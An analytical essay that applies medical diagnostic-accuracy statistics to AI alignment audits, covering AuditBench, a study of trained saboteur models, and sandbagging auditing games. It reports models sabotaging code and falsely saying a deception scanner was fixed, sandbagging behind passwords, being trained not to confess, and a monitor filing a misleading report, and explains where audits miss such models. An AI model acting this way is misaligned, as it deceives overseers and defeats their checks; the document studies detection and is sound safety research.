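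*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) gives real figures for the cervical smear test. All 1,781 women in the data also had a direct examination of the cervix, with a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. Some women had come for routine screening, and others had come because an earlier smear had shown abnormalities.

| | Routine screening | Referral clinic |
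|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Women with precancerous or cancerous changes | 70 (5%) | 285 (62%) |
| Sensitivity of the smear | 70% | 93% |
| Specificity of the smear | 94% | 60% |

Part of the difference arose because the people reading the smears knew each woman's history. When two pathologists read the smears without knowing the history and settled their disagreements, the gap in sensitivity narrowed from 23 percentage points to 14 (75% against 89%). The rest probably reflects differences between the women.

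Usher-Smith and colleagues call this variation a *spectrum effect*, because it is real and each figure is valid for its own group. It becomes a bias when someone applies one group's figure to another, such as by quoting 93% to women who come for routine screening. Elie and Coste define spectrum bias more narrowly, as variation that also changes how informative a positive or negative result is about the patient.

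Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025), in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, model a swab test that is positive whenever a person's airways contain more than a certain quantity of bacteria. With the same threshold throughout, the test would detect 33% of all people with tuberculosis in the general population, 55% of those with a cough and 68% of those who seek care for their symptoms. They therefore regard the threshold as the true characteristic of the test, while its sensitivity also depends on the patients. Similarly, AuditBench's figure of 58.0% for the best tool depends on both the agent and the 56 particular models it audited.

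### How much severe cases inflate accuracy

A case-control study, which recruits people known to be ill and, separately, people known to be well, has the narrowest range of patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes these groups as "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". The very sick patients raise the measured sensitivity, and the very healthy ones raise the measured specificity. An auditing study that compares model organisms with clean models has the same design, since the researchers make the affected models themselves and usually give them a behaviour strong enough to measure.

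Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies to see how much such designs matter. Case-control studies overestimated accuracy threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from one population. The comparison uses the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

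A test with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 21. A test with 80% sensitivity and 94% specificity has a ratio of about 63, three times as high. A threefold overestimate of the ratio could therefore understate an auditor's miss rate by a third and its false alarm rate by 40%.

The size of the overestimate varies widely. Pavlou and colleagues also cite a later review that estimates it at 4.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3 because only five of the studies compared severe cases with healthy controls. *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* reports that tests for one type of antibody detected 93.1% of infections in case-control studies and 83.2% in other studies, while tests for a second type had almost the same sensitivity in both. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal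 tuberculosis*, excluding the four studies with separately recruited controls made no material difference, although the sensitivity estimate from the remaining five was imprecise, ranging from 59% to 92%.

Researchers have to measure how an auditing study's detection rate changes with the kind of model, because no standard reduction can correct the rate.

### Pooled rates depend on the case mix

The overall sensitivity in a study is the average of the sensitivities in its groups, weighted by each group's share of the affected cases:

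pooled sensitivity = (share of group 1 × sensitivity in group 1) + (share of group 2 × sensitivity in group 2) + …

In the smear data, 20% of the women with precancerous or cancerous changes came from screening and 80% from the referral clinic. The pooled sensitivity is therefore 0.20 × 70% + 0.80 × 93%, or about 88%, which is too high for screening and too low for the referral clinic.

AuditBench's easiest group combines training on documents with imitation of conversations without confessions. The hardest combines demonstrations with KTO. Two test sets made up of these groups would give very different results for the same auditor:

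90% easy models: 0.9 × 51.3% + 0.1 × 22.2% ≈ 48%

10% easy models: 0.1 × 51.3% + 0.9 × 22.2% ≈ 25%

AuditBench's four groups are equal in size, so each has a weight of one quarter. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with imitation training and 82.6% of runs on those with KTO. Across both groups, it succeeded in 379 of 448 runs, or about 85%. It succeeded in about 520 runs overall, so it succeeded in about 141 of the 448 runs on models trained by demonstration, or about 31%.

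The tool probably reached 85% in large part because it makes the models write raw text, the same format from which they had learned their behaviour. A developer whose model acquired a fault in some other way has little reason to expect the same success.

The case mix can also change which tools look useful. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools, which read or alter the target model's internal activity. On the easiest group, these tools raised the agent's average success by 6.7 percentage points, from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On the hardest group, they lowered it by 3.8 points. In a test set of these two groups, white-box tools would appear to help if more than 36% of the models came from the easiest group, and to do harm if fewer did.

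Readers who think a study's mix is unrealistic can put their own shares into the formula if the study reports each group's rate. Whatever shares they choose, the result will lie between the lowest and highest group rates.

### What makes a model organism easy to audit

If a behaviour appears in a fraction *p* of conversations, an auditor who holds 30 independent conversations will see it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰. The auditor is practically certain to see a behaviour that appears in half of all conversations, but has only a 26% chance of seeing one that appears in 1% of them. With ordinary chat alone, the AuditBench agent reliably identified flattery and self-promotion, but rarely identified the behaviour of a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else.

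Some model organisms also confess when questioned. In AuditBench, models trained on documents about a behaviour confess to it more readily than models trained on demonstrations, even after training against confession. This may be because the documents describe the behaviour in words the model can repeat, whereas demonstrations only show it.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from the 2025 auditing game on Llama 3.3 70B. At first, an automated questioner could get this replica to reveal its objective. After the researchers trained it not to confess, it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the objective.

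Two other techniques sometimes worked on the original model but almost completely failed on the replica. When Marks and colleagues had the original write the user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed something about reward-model errors. When they had it continue a text about the assistant in the third person, 11.4% did. The two models have the same hidden objective but differ in their base model and in parts of their training. An auditor that relied on these techniques would get very different results on the two models.

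Training can also leave traces inside the model. Researchers usually make an organism by *narrow fine-tuning*, which is extra training on data mostly about the planted behaviour. Julian Minder and colleagues compared the internal activity of such models with that of the originals. They amplified the average difference and added it to the model's activity while it wrote. This often revealed the behaviour. Mixing unrelated data into the training weakened the effect. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models may therefore be easier to audit than models whose problems emerge more diffusely.

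In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters when the behaviour is equally strong. Using seven training methods, they gave small models of about one billion parameters harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases within six percentage points of a reference version. Then they tried to identify the quirks with four tools that read or alter the models' internal activity.

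For most combinations of quirk and tool, the easiest and hardest of the 61 models differed substantially in difficulty. Models were often harder to read when a stage of their original training was repeated with the quirk worked into the data, which is closer to how a real model might acquire a fault than a separate stage added at the end. Otherwise, no training method was consistently easy or hard across quirks, tools and base models. Researchers therefore cannot predict how difficult a new model organism will be from its training method alone.

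Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 models by distillation, in which a fresh model learns from the answers of an existing model organism. The hidden behaviour of these models was generally far harder to read from their internal activity than that of the others. Yet Prasanna and colleagues' distilled copies of AuditBench models disclosed their hidden behaviour more readily than the originals did. The two studies used different models and behaviours, but their results suggest that how hard a model is to audit depends on the kind of audit, since distillation can hide a behaviour from tools that read internal activity while making it easier to find by questioning the model.

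Narrow training can damage the rest of the model, which may alert an auditor or make the audit harder. For example, some retrained AuditBench models wandered off topic or invented facts, such as the exact number of parameters in PRISM-4, which could alert an auditor. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes a harder case, a model organism that decides whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule. It had been trained to answer with a single "yes" or "no" and had lost the ability to explain its decisions, so an auditor who asked for its reasons learned nothing.

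### Validating the organisms

Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should compare every organism with the model it came from, and propose these measures:

| Property | How to measure it | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Its rate on prompts that should trigger it and on matched prompts that should not | High on the first, low on the second |
| Knowledge | Accuracy on general and specialist test questions | Same as the original |
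| Chat quality | A language model's grades for ordinary conversations | Same as the original |
| Natural reasoning | How often a judge can tell the organism's written reasoning from the original's | 50%, as by guessing |
| Natural internal activity | Share of words decoded from the difference in activity that relate to the planted behaviour | 0% |

They list eleven earlier works on model organisms, all of which report how often the behaviour appears. Only four fully report knowledge, and none fully reports chat quality. They credit AuditBench only for reporting the behaviour, but its current version also includes a spot check of three retrained models, which kept 95.4% of the original Llama's instruction-following performance.

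To see whether these properties affect an audit, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to medical questions. The three biases were towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating young patients aggressively, and giving Asian patients low doses. The training covered only the choice of answer, so any written reasoning was the model's own. An auditing agent saw ten biased answers from each organism and could then question it for up to 15 turns. A language model scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5. The researchers audited each of the 163 organisms three times.

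Some organisms wrote the bias into their reasoning, for example by using a patient's race as a reason for the dose. Without white-box tools, the agent tended to succeed more often on organisms that did this in a larger share of their biased answers (correlation 0.79). A bias is easier to identify when the model states it in its reasoning, so a test set full of such models would overstate the agent's performance on models that don't.

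The correlation of 0.79 warrants some caution because the 163 organisms cover only three biases. The agent found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily, and differences between the biases may account for much of the correlation. Wang and colleagues also stress that their results do not establish causation.

Their other correlations differ in sign. Better chat quality went with fewer bias-related words in one internal readout among the gender-bias organisms (a correlation of −0.40), while better medical accuracy went with more such words among the race-bias organisms (+0.49). Researchers should therefore report any damage to a model's abilities, but cannot assume that it makes the audit easier.

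Wang and colleagues recommend two ways to limit the damage. One is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and preserved more of the original's abilities than imitating target answers did. The other is to blend the trained model with the original:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights

For one age-bias organism, *q* = 0.8 barely changed the rate of biased answers, but at 0.6 or less it fell below the required minimum. Moving towards the original model also restored medical accuracy. The same formula could produce cases of graded difficulty. Auditing one organism at several values of *q* would show how weak a behaviour has to be before the agent starts to miss it.

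They advise against mixing general chat data into the training, although Minder and colleagues recommended it to reduce internal traces. The chat data changed how the organisms wrote. After one mixture, 11.1% of their reasoning texts contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. But these organisms had almost no internal traces to begin with, so mixing could not have helped them much. For organisms with strong traces, the benefit may still outweigh the change in style.

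### Choosing a test set when the real case mix is unknown

Medical researchers can avoid much of the problem with *consecutive sampling*, which means including every eligible patient who arrives during a set period. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. A study of consecutive patients found a sensitivity of 70%, while studies that did not recruit consecutively reported 100%.

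Unlike medical researchers, who can recruit patients from a clinic, auditing researchers have no representative collection of models with hidden problems, so nobody knows what share of such models would disclose the problem or show it only rarely. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that researchers should test auditors on many different types of models, since it is unclear which type best represents future frontier models.

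A good way to choose the models is to combine every behaviour with every training method, as AuditBench does. If all the flattering models had learned from documents and all the disloyal ones from demonstrations, a difference in the auditor's success rate could come from either the behaviour or the training. With a full grid, researchers can separate the two. The grid should include some cases that are likely to be hard, such as models trained with KTO or models that acquired the behaviour at an earlier stage of training.

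Researchers can also apply the principle of consecutive sampling by including every model organism that meets a criterion they set beforehand. If they train 60 organisms and audit 40, they should explain why they didn't audit the other 20.

Readers also need to know how difficult the chosen models are to audit. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that STARD asks medical researchers to report how severe the disease was among their patients. Kendall and colleagues recommend describing patients along several dimensions and comparing new tests with established ones in the same people. Similarly, auditing studies could run the same simple chat-only agent on every target model. If that agent succeeds in 30% of runs in one study and 60% in another, the second study's models are probably easier to audit, at least through conversation.

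An invented description of a test set might read:

> The study includes all 40 organisms that showed the planted behaviour on at least half of the prompts designed to trigger it. Twenty learned the behaviour from documents and 20 from demonstrations. In ordinary conversations, the behaviour appeared between 1% and 80% of the time, with a median of 12%. Nine models confessed at least once in 50 direct questions. The chat-only agent succeeded in 30% of runs.

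A single pooled rate still requires a choice of weights. Equal weights are convenient, but they do not make the mix realistic. Researchers who cannot justify one mix can report several, as in this calculation for AuditBench's best tool:

| Share of document-trained models | Pooled success rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 79% |
| 50% (the actual benchmark) | 58% |
| 10% | 37% |

These figures assume that the success rate within each group stays the same when the groups' shares change. They also cover only mixtures of the model types in AuditBench, and a model with a different training history could be easier or harder to audit than any of them.

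## Testing clean models and counting false alarms

An auditor that flags every model has a detection rate of 100%, so reweighting the case mix cannot make up for a lack of clean models. AuditBench has none, and its agent must always finish with a list of suspected behaviours, so it would list some even for a model with nothing planted.

Some of the agent's tools produce false leads. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered the target models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often falsely confessed to being misaligned in ways they were not, and the agent investigated these confessions. In AuditBench, such mistakes show up only as wasted effort and a lower success rate. On a clean model, the same false confession could lead to a false alarm.

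To measure specificity, researchers have to mix clean models with affected ones and let the agent answer that it found nothing. They also have to remeasure the detection rate, because an agent allowed to answer "nothing" will sometimes do so for an affected model.

### The overt-saboteur study

Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, generate training data and monitor other AI agents. A hostile model could therefore damage the safety work on its successors. Anthropic argues that its current models are unlikely to do this, based partly on the audits it runs before release. In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether such an audit would catch a hostile model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic and called them "overt" because the training did not teach them to evade auditors.

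All five models in the study come from Sonnet 4.5 Internal, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. To produce training examples, the researchers gave this model a system prompt telling it to sabotage Anthropic and let it plan in a scratchpad before answering. They then removed the prompt and the scratchpad from the examples and trained the saboteurs on the rest, so that they learned to sabotage without instructions.

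| Model | Status | Training added to Sonnet 4.5 Internal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign | None |
| 2 | Benign | Documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave |
| 3 | Saboteur | Subtle sabotage of internal coding tasks and internal questions |
| 4 | Saboteur | Subtle sabotage of internal coding tasks, and documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic over safety violations |
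| 5 | Saboteur | Egregious sabotage of internal coding tasks |

The researchers checked the training by having a language model grade answers to new tasks. The grader found clear sabotage, such as destruction that no honest mistake could explain, in some answers from every saboteur and in none from the benign models. When it checked for subtle flaws instead, it found some in the benign models' answers too.

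The audit used Anthropic's internal version of Petri with the settings of a real pre-release audit, and produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, a co-author who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the models from the results. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

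Some of the evidence was blatant. When asked to repair a crashing program that scans AI outputs for signs of deception, Model 5 deleted the patterns the program searches for and reported that the program was fixed. Model 4, while considering whether a request was a test, wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

On its own, the agent flagged only model 5. It had also obtained incriminating transcripts from models 3 and 4, and had almost always scored and summarised them correctly individually. But it left them out of its overall reports, and the average scores did not reveal them. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.08 points. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, especially those for bizarre behaviour. An agent's report should therefore include the highest scores and the number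 of transcripts above a set level, as well as the averages.

The averages were also hard to interpret because the benign models misbehaved more than the released version of Sonnet 4.5. In one transcript, Sonnet 4.5 Internal was acting as a monitor and gave a clearly false and misleading report. Treutlein and colleagues note that the average scores would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if the benign models had been as well behaved as the released one. But a cut-off just above the released model's scores would probably have flagged both benign models too. If the released model had been the only clean case, the test would have appeared to make no errors, even though it could not separate models 3 and 4 from the benign ones.

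### What five models can show

Flagging three out of three saboteurs gives an estimated sensitivity of 100%, and clearing two out of two benign models gives an estimated specificity of 100%. With so few models, the true rates could be much lower.

| Result | Count | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Saboteurs flagged by Bowman with the agent | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| Benign models passed by Bowman with the agent | 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% |
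| Saboteurs surfaced by the agent alone | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |

An exact interval contains every true rate compatible with the result. An auditor that catches 29% of such saboteurs would catch three out of three about 2.5% of the time (0.29³). Since 2.5% is the conventional cutoff at each end of a 95% interval, 29% is the lower limit. For two out of two, the lower limit is 16%, since 0.16² is also about 2.5%. The common "plus or minus" formula, which relies on the normal curve, fails here because it gives three out of three an interval from 100% to 100%.

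The result is still good evidence that the audit beats guessing, because tossing a coin for each model would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. But an auditor who knew that exactly three were saboteurs would have a 1 in 10 chance of guessing them all, so studies should state what the auditors knew about the number of saboteurs.

The counts give much weaker support to the claim that the agent needs a human partner. Bowman and the agent differed on two saboteurs, and if they were equally good, both differences would favour Bowman a quarter of the time. The transcripts are better evidence because they show what the agent's summaries left out.

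These intervals cover only the luck of the draw among similar models. Whether the result carries over to production models is a separate question.

### Choosing clean models

Ideally, clean models differ from the affected ones only in lacking the behaviour. The untouched base model is a poor choice as the only clean model, because extra training can leave traces of its own. An agent that flagged every retrained model would then get a perfect score.

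A better choice is a clean twin, a model given the same kind of training but not taught the behaviour. For an AuditBench model trained by demonstration, researchers could replace the 3,000 demonstrations with ordinary conversations and keep the rest of the training, including the training against confession. For a model trained on documents, they could write 40,000 documents about evaluations of PRISM-4 that found nothing unusual. The saboteur study does this only in part. Model 2 learned from documents, as model 4 did, but no benign model learned from honest answers to the internal coding tasks.

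Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, used twins to study a simulated supply chain, in which six AI agents each handle one step and file a report. Every case with a defect had a twin without one. This made it possible to calculate how well the agents' alarms separated the two groups:

J = share of defective cases flagged − share of clean cases flagged

J is 0 for an agent that flags everything, and it averages 0 for one that flags at random. The two invented agents from earlier both had a detection rate of 70%, but J is 60 percentage points for the one with 90% specificity and 10 for the one with 40%.

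Arslan also had a separate AI auditor read the six reports and name the step where the defect arose. In 7,996 clean cases where none of the six agents had raised an alarm, this auditor never blamed a step. In clean cases where one of them had raised a false alarm, it blamed an innocent step 34.4% of the time when one model ran the chain and 62.6% when another did. A study that used only clean cases without alarms would have found a false-alarm rate of zero for the auditor. The clean models in an auditing study should therefore include some with harmless oddities that look suspicious.

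*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) deliberately included clean models. A model is sandbagging if it hides how capable it is. One team built five models, and a second team of three or four people had to find the sandbaggers. Each sandbagger did worse on some tests unless its prompt contained a "password", such as an unusual string of characters, so its makers could prove it still had the ability. The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. They then had 80 more, during which they could also train the models.

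| Model | Status | Distinctive feature | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger | Imitates a weaker model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger | Underperforms on hacking exercises and has Baobab's oddities | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | Overuses double negatives and repeats the answer options | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | Sometimes switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
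| Yew | Benign | Small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

To classify a model correctly, the auditors had to give a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and a benign model at most 50%. By this standard, they classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Their worst false alarm was Yew, a padded copy of the model they had received as a trusted reference. They expected a model of its apparent size to do better and found its failures suspicious. An AI agent that analysed transcripts for them also raised false alarms. It suggested that Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on one test might be deliberate because it was so close to half.

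In an earlier trial game, the auditors raised no false alarms on three benign models, none of which had such oddities. Taylor and colleagues conclude that oddities make false alarms much harder to avoid. They probably do, but they are not the whole explanation, because Yew had no trained oddity and still attracted the most suspicion. Some affected models need the same oddities, as Oak has here. Otherwise, an auditor could learn that odd models are safe.

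### Making sure that clean models are clean

A model can be free of the planted behaviour and still have a real problem. To guard against this, Taylor and colleagues required every benign model to score no more than five percentage points below the model it came from, and a referee read transcripts for signs of bad intent. The researchers left the hacking exercises out for two models, Baobab and Maple, because training had lowered their scores by around ten points and the researchers could not rule out that the models were hiding their ability.

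*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) shows how much such problems can distort a false-alarm rate. An AI auditor flagged 12 of the 74 scientific reports that Dong had built as clean, or 16%. On review, eight of the 12 flags pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident, such as a unit that contradicted the documentation. Without those eight reports, the rate is 4 in 66, or 6%.

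The corrected rate also has weaknesses. Language models did all the rating in Dong's study, and this review covered only the flagged reports. Some of the 62 unflagged reports may also have defects that the auditor missed. It is fairer to examine every clean case in the same way, preferably before the audit.

Whether a flag counts as a false alarm also depends on how the target condition is defined. The misleading monitoring report by Sonnet 4.5 Internal was a real fault, so flagging it would be correct in an audit for any misalignment, but that report alone would not justify calling the model a saboteur in an audit for sabotage.

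### Thresholds

Many audits produce a score or a probability, and someone has to choose the level above which a model counts as flagged. Lowering this threshold catches more affected models but also flags more clean ones. The second-phase probabilities from Taylor and colleagues show this trade-off:

| Flag a model if its probability is at least | Sandbaggers flagged | Benign models flagged |
|---|---|---|
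| 96% | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 90% | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 49% | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen affected model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. The auditors' probabilities give 33% in the first phase (two of the six possible pairs) and 58% in the second (three and a half of six).

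The 96% threshold looks best in the table, but only someone who knew the answers could have picked it. Taylor and colleagues also think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities to meet the winning conditions. Researchers should therefore fix the threshold before the audit and also report results at several others.

The choice of which findings to count can reverse a comparison between auditors. In another part of the study, Dong had two AI models look for faults in 110 short programs that had failed a hidden set of tests and 150 that had passed. One rule counted only findings serious enough to block the program, and the other counted any finding.

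| Auditor model and rule | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, serious findings only | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, any finding | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, serious findings only | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Sonnet 4.6 flagged defective and correct programs almost equally often under the stricter rule, so its flags carried hardly any information. Under the looser rule, its flag rates for the two groups differed by 25 percentage points, the widest gap of any model. The models also ran with different sampling settings, so the table does not show which is the better auditor in general. Each model read every program eight times, and a program counted as flagged if any one reading flagged it, which raises false alarms as well as detections.

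Instructions can have a similar effect. Dong's auditor checked single steps of scientific programs, but its instructions at first described the whole problem. It flagged 68.7% of the correct steps, sometimes on the grounds that a step did not solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the instructions to focus on the single step, the false alarm rate fell to 36.0%, but the share of defective steps flagged also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

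The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If a person reads the evidence each time, as Bowman did, the agent can use a low threshold and leave the person to reject the false alarms. If a flag alone delays a release, false alarms do more harm, so the threshold should be higher.

### What a flag or a clean audit is worth

A developer who has just received an audit result wants to know how likely it is that the model has the problem. Sensitivity and specificity do not answer this directly, because they describe how the audit behaves when the model's condition is already known. The answer comes from the predictive values:

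- The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged models that have the problem.
- The *negative predictive value* is the share of passed models that do not have it.

Both depend on the *prevalence*, the share of all audited models that have the problem. In the following example, a developer audits 1,000 models, 50 of which (5%) have the problem, with a specificity of 90%. The 5% and 90% are assumptions, because nobody knows how many real models have hidden problems and AuditBench cannot be used to estimate specificity. The two sensitivities, 58% and 22%, are AuditBench's success rates for its best tool and for its hardest group of models. They are only stand-ins for the sensitivity of a real audit, because AuditBench's agent knew that a behaviour was present and had ten guesses at it.

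| | Sensitivity 58% | Sensitivity 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Affected models flagged | 29 | 11 |
| Clean models flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 29 / 124 = 23% | 11 / 106 = 10% |
| Affected models passed | 21 | 39 |
| Clean models passed | 855 | 855 |
| Risk that remains after a clean audit | 21 / 876 = 2.4% | 39 / 894 = 4.4% |

Even with the higher sensitivity, about three in four flags are false alarms, because there are 19 times as many clean models as affected ones. A clean audit lowers the risk that a model is affected from 5% to 2.4% with the higher sensitivity, but only to 4.4% with the lower.

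*Likelihood ratios* separate the strength of the evidence from the prevalence:

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Multiplying a likelihood ratio by the odds that the model had the problem before the audit gives the odds after it. A prevalence of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. With 58% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the positive likelihood ratio is 0.58 / 0.10 = 5.8. A flag therefore raises the odds to 0.053 × 5.8 = 0.31, which is a probability of 23%. The negative likelihood ratio is 0.42 / 0.90 = 0.47, so a clean audit roughly halves the odds. With 22% sensitivity and the same specificity, the negative ratio is 0.87, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the audit provided no information.

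The same calculation works for single pieces of evidence. Shenoy and colleagues counted claims of deliberate underperformance, which were 2.1 times as common in responses from affected models as in those from comparable models without the behaviour. One such claim therefore roughly doubles the odds that a model is affected.

Higher specificity mainly makes flags more reliable. If it were 99% in the example, a flag would be correct 75% of the time instead of 23%, but the risk after a clean audit would fall only from 2.4% to 2.2%. Lowering that risk substantially requires higher sensitivity.

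Predictive values from a validation study do not carry over to practice, because researchers choose the prevalence when they choose the models. In the saboteur study it was 60%. The next table keeps sensitivity at 58% and specificity at 90% and changes only the prevalence:

| Share of models affected | Chance that a flag is right | Risk after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 23% | 2.4% |
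| 20% | 59% | 10% |
| 60% | 90% | 41% |

Developers who disagree about the prevalence can apply the same likelihood ratios to their own prevalence estimates. The ratios still depend on the case mix, because sensitivity and specificity depend on it.

### How many clean models a study needs

When affected models are rare, a small error in specificity makes a large difference to the value of a flag, so the number of clean models matters a great deal. If an auditor raises no false alarms on *n* clean models, the highest false-alarm rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

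upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 / *n* once *n* is about 30 or more

| Clean models, none flagged | Upper limit of the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

These limits are one-sided because only the upper bound matters here. The upper end of a two-sided exact interval is slightly higher, at 11.6% for 30 models. An auditor that raises no false alarms on 30 clean models could therefore still have a false-alarm rate near 10%, the rate assumed in the worked example.

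The published auditing games are far smaller. Their exact two-sided intervals are so wide that they rule out very little:

| Study | Clean models flagged | 95% interval for the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues, human with agent | 0 of 2 | 0% to 84% |
| Taylor and colleagues, trial game | 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |
| Taylor and colleagues, final game, phase 1 | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
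| Taylor and colleagues, final game, phase 2 | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |

Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. Samples can be larger when cases are easy to make. Dong's auditor, for example, flagged 4 of 140 clean tables of scientific data (2.9%).

The clean models also have to be reasonably independent of each other. Thirty audits of one clean model are not a substitute for auditing 30 models, because the same quirks are present in every audit. Thirty clean models built on Llama 3.3 are better, but they share Llama's quirks, and an agent that mistakes one of these for a hidden behaviour may flag most of the models. Using several base models reduces this risk.

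A flag is hard to interpret even after the agent has been tested on 30 independent clean models. If the agent flags three of them, its estimated specificity is 90%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 73% to 98%. If 5% of models are affected and the agent's sensitivity is 58%, the chance that a flag is right could be anywhere from 10% to 59%.

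## Repeating audits and measuring agreement between runs

An agent can audit the same model many times, and its results may differ from run to run, but the calculations so far treat an audit as one run with one result. Whether extra runs are worthwhile depends on how the agent's successes are spread over the models, which a pooled detection rate does not show.

### Two auditors with the same detection rate

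Suppose 14 models each have a different planted behaviour. A steady auditor always finds the same seven behaviours and never finds the other seven. An erratic auditor has a 50% chance of finding each behaviour in each run. Both have a detection rate of 50%, but repeating the audits helps only the erratic auditor find more behaviours.

| Runs per model | Behaviours the steady auditor finds at least once | Behaviours the erratic auditor finds at least once (expected) |
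|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 7 | 14.0 |

A developer with the steady auditor needs another tool or auditor to find the missing seven, while a developer with the erratic one needs more runs and a way to decide which of several conflicting reports is right.

Real agents fall between these extremes. The evaluation agent built by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic failed mainly on a small set of subtle or rare behaviours, so running it again would probably not have helped much. Boyer's reading-group notes describe another experiment, in which an investigator agent audited models with ten different behaviours, 50 times each. It failed to identify two of the behaviours: hard-coding test results and deliberately underperforming on research.

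### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

If an agent detects the problem in a model with probability *p*, two independent runs agree when both succeed or both fail:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

For the steady auditor, *p* is always 1 or 0, so the agreement is 100%. For the erratic auditor it is 0.5² + 0.5² = 50%, which is also what two tossed coins would give. Raw agreement therefore needs a correction for the agreement that chance alone would produce. One such measure is the share of the variance that comes from differences between models:

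chance-corrected agreement = variance between models / total variance

Calculating the ratio starts with scoring each success as 1 and each failure as 0. The total variance of single results is *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the pooled detection rate, so it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both auditors. The variance between models is the variance of their detection probabilities. The steady auditor's probabilities are all 0.5 away from the average, so this variance is 0.5² = 0.25 and the ratio is 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. The erratic auditor's probabilities are all equal, so the variance between models and the ratio are both 0.

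| Auditor | Detection probabilities | Pooled rate | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Seven at 100%, seven at 0% | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| Intermediate | Seven at 80%, seven at 20% | 50% | 68% | 0.36 |
| Erratic | All at 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

For yes-or-no results, the more familiar formula (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) gives the same number. For the intermediate auditor, this is (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36.

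The ratio is a form of the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), long used in medicine to check whether repeated measurements of a patient agree. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) applied it to AI agents that answer questions using web searches, running most agents 64 times on each question. On the hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time with an ICC of 0.63.

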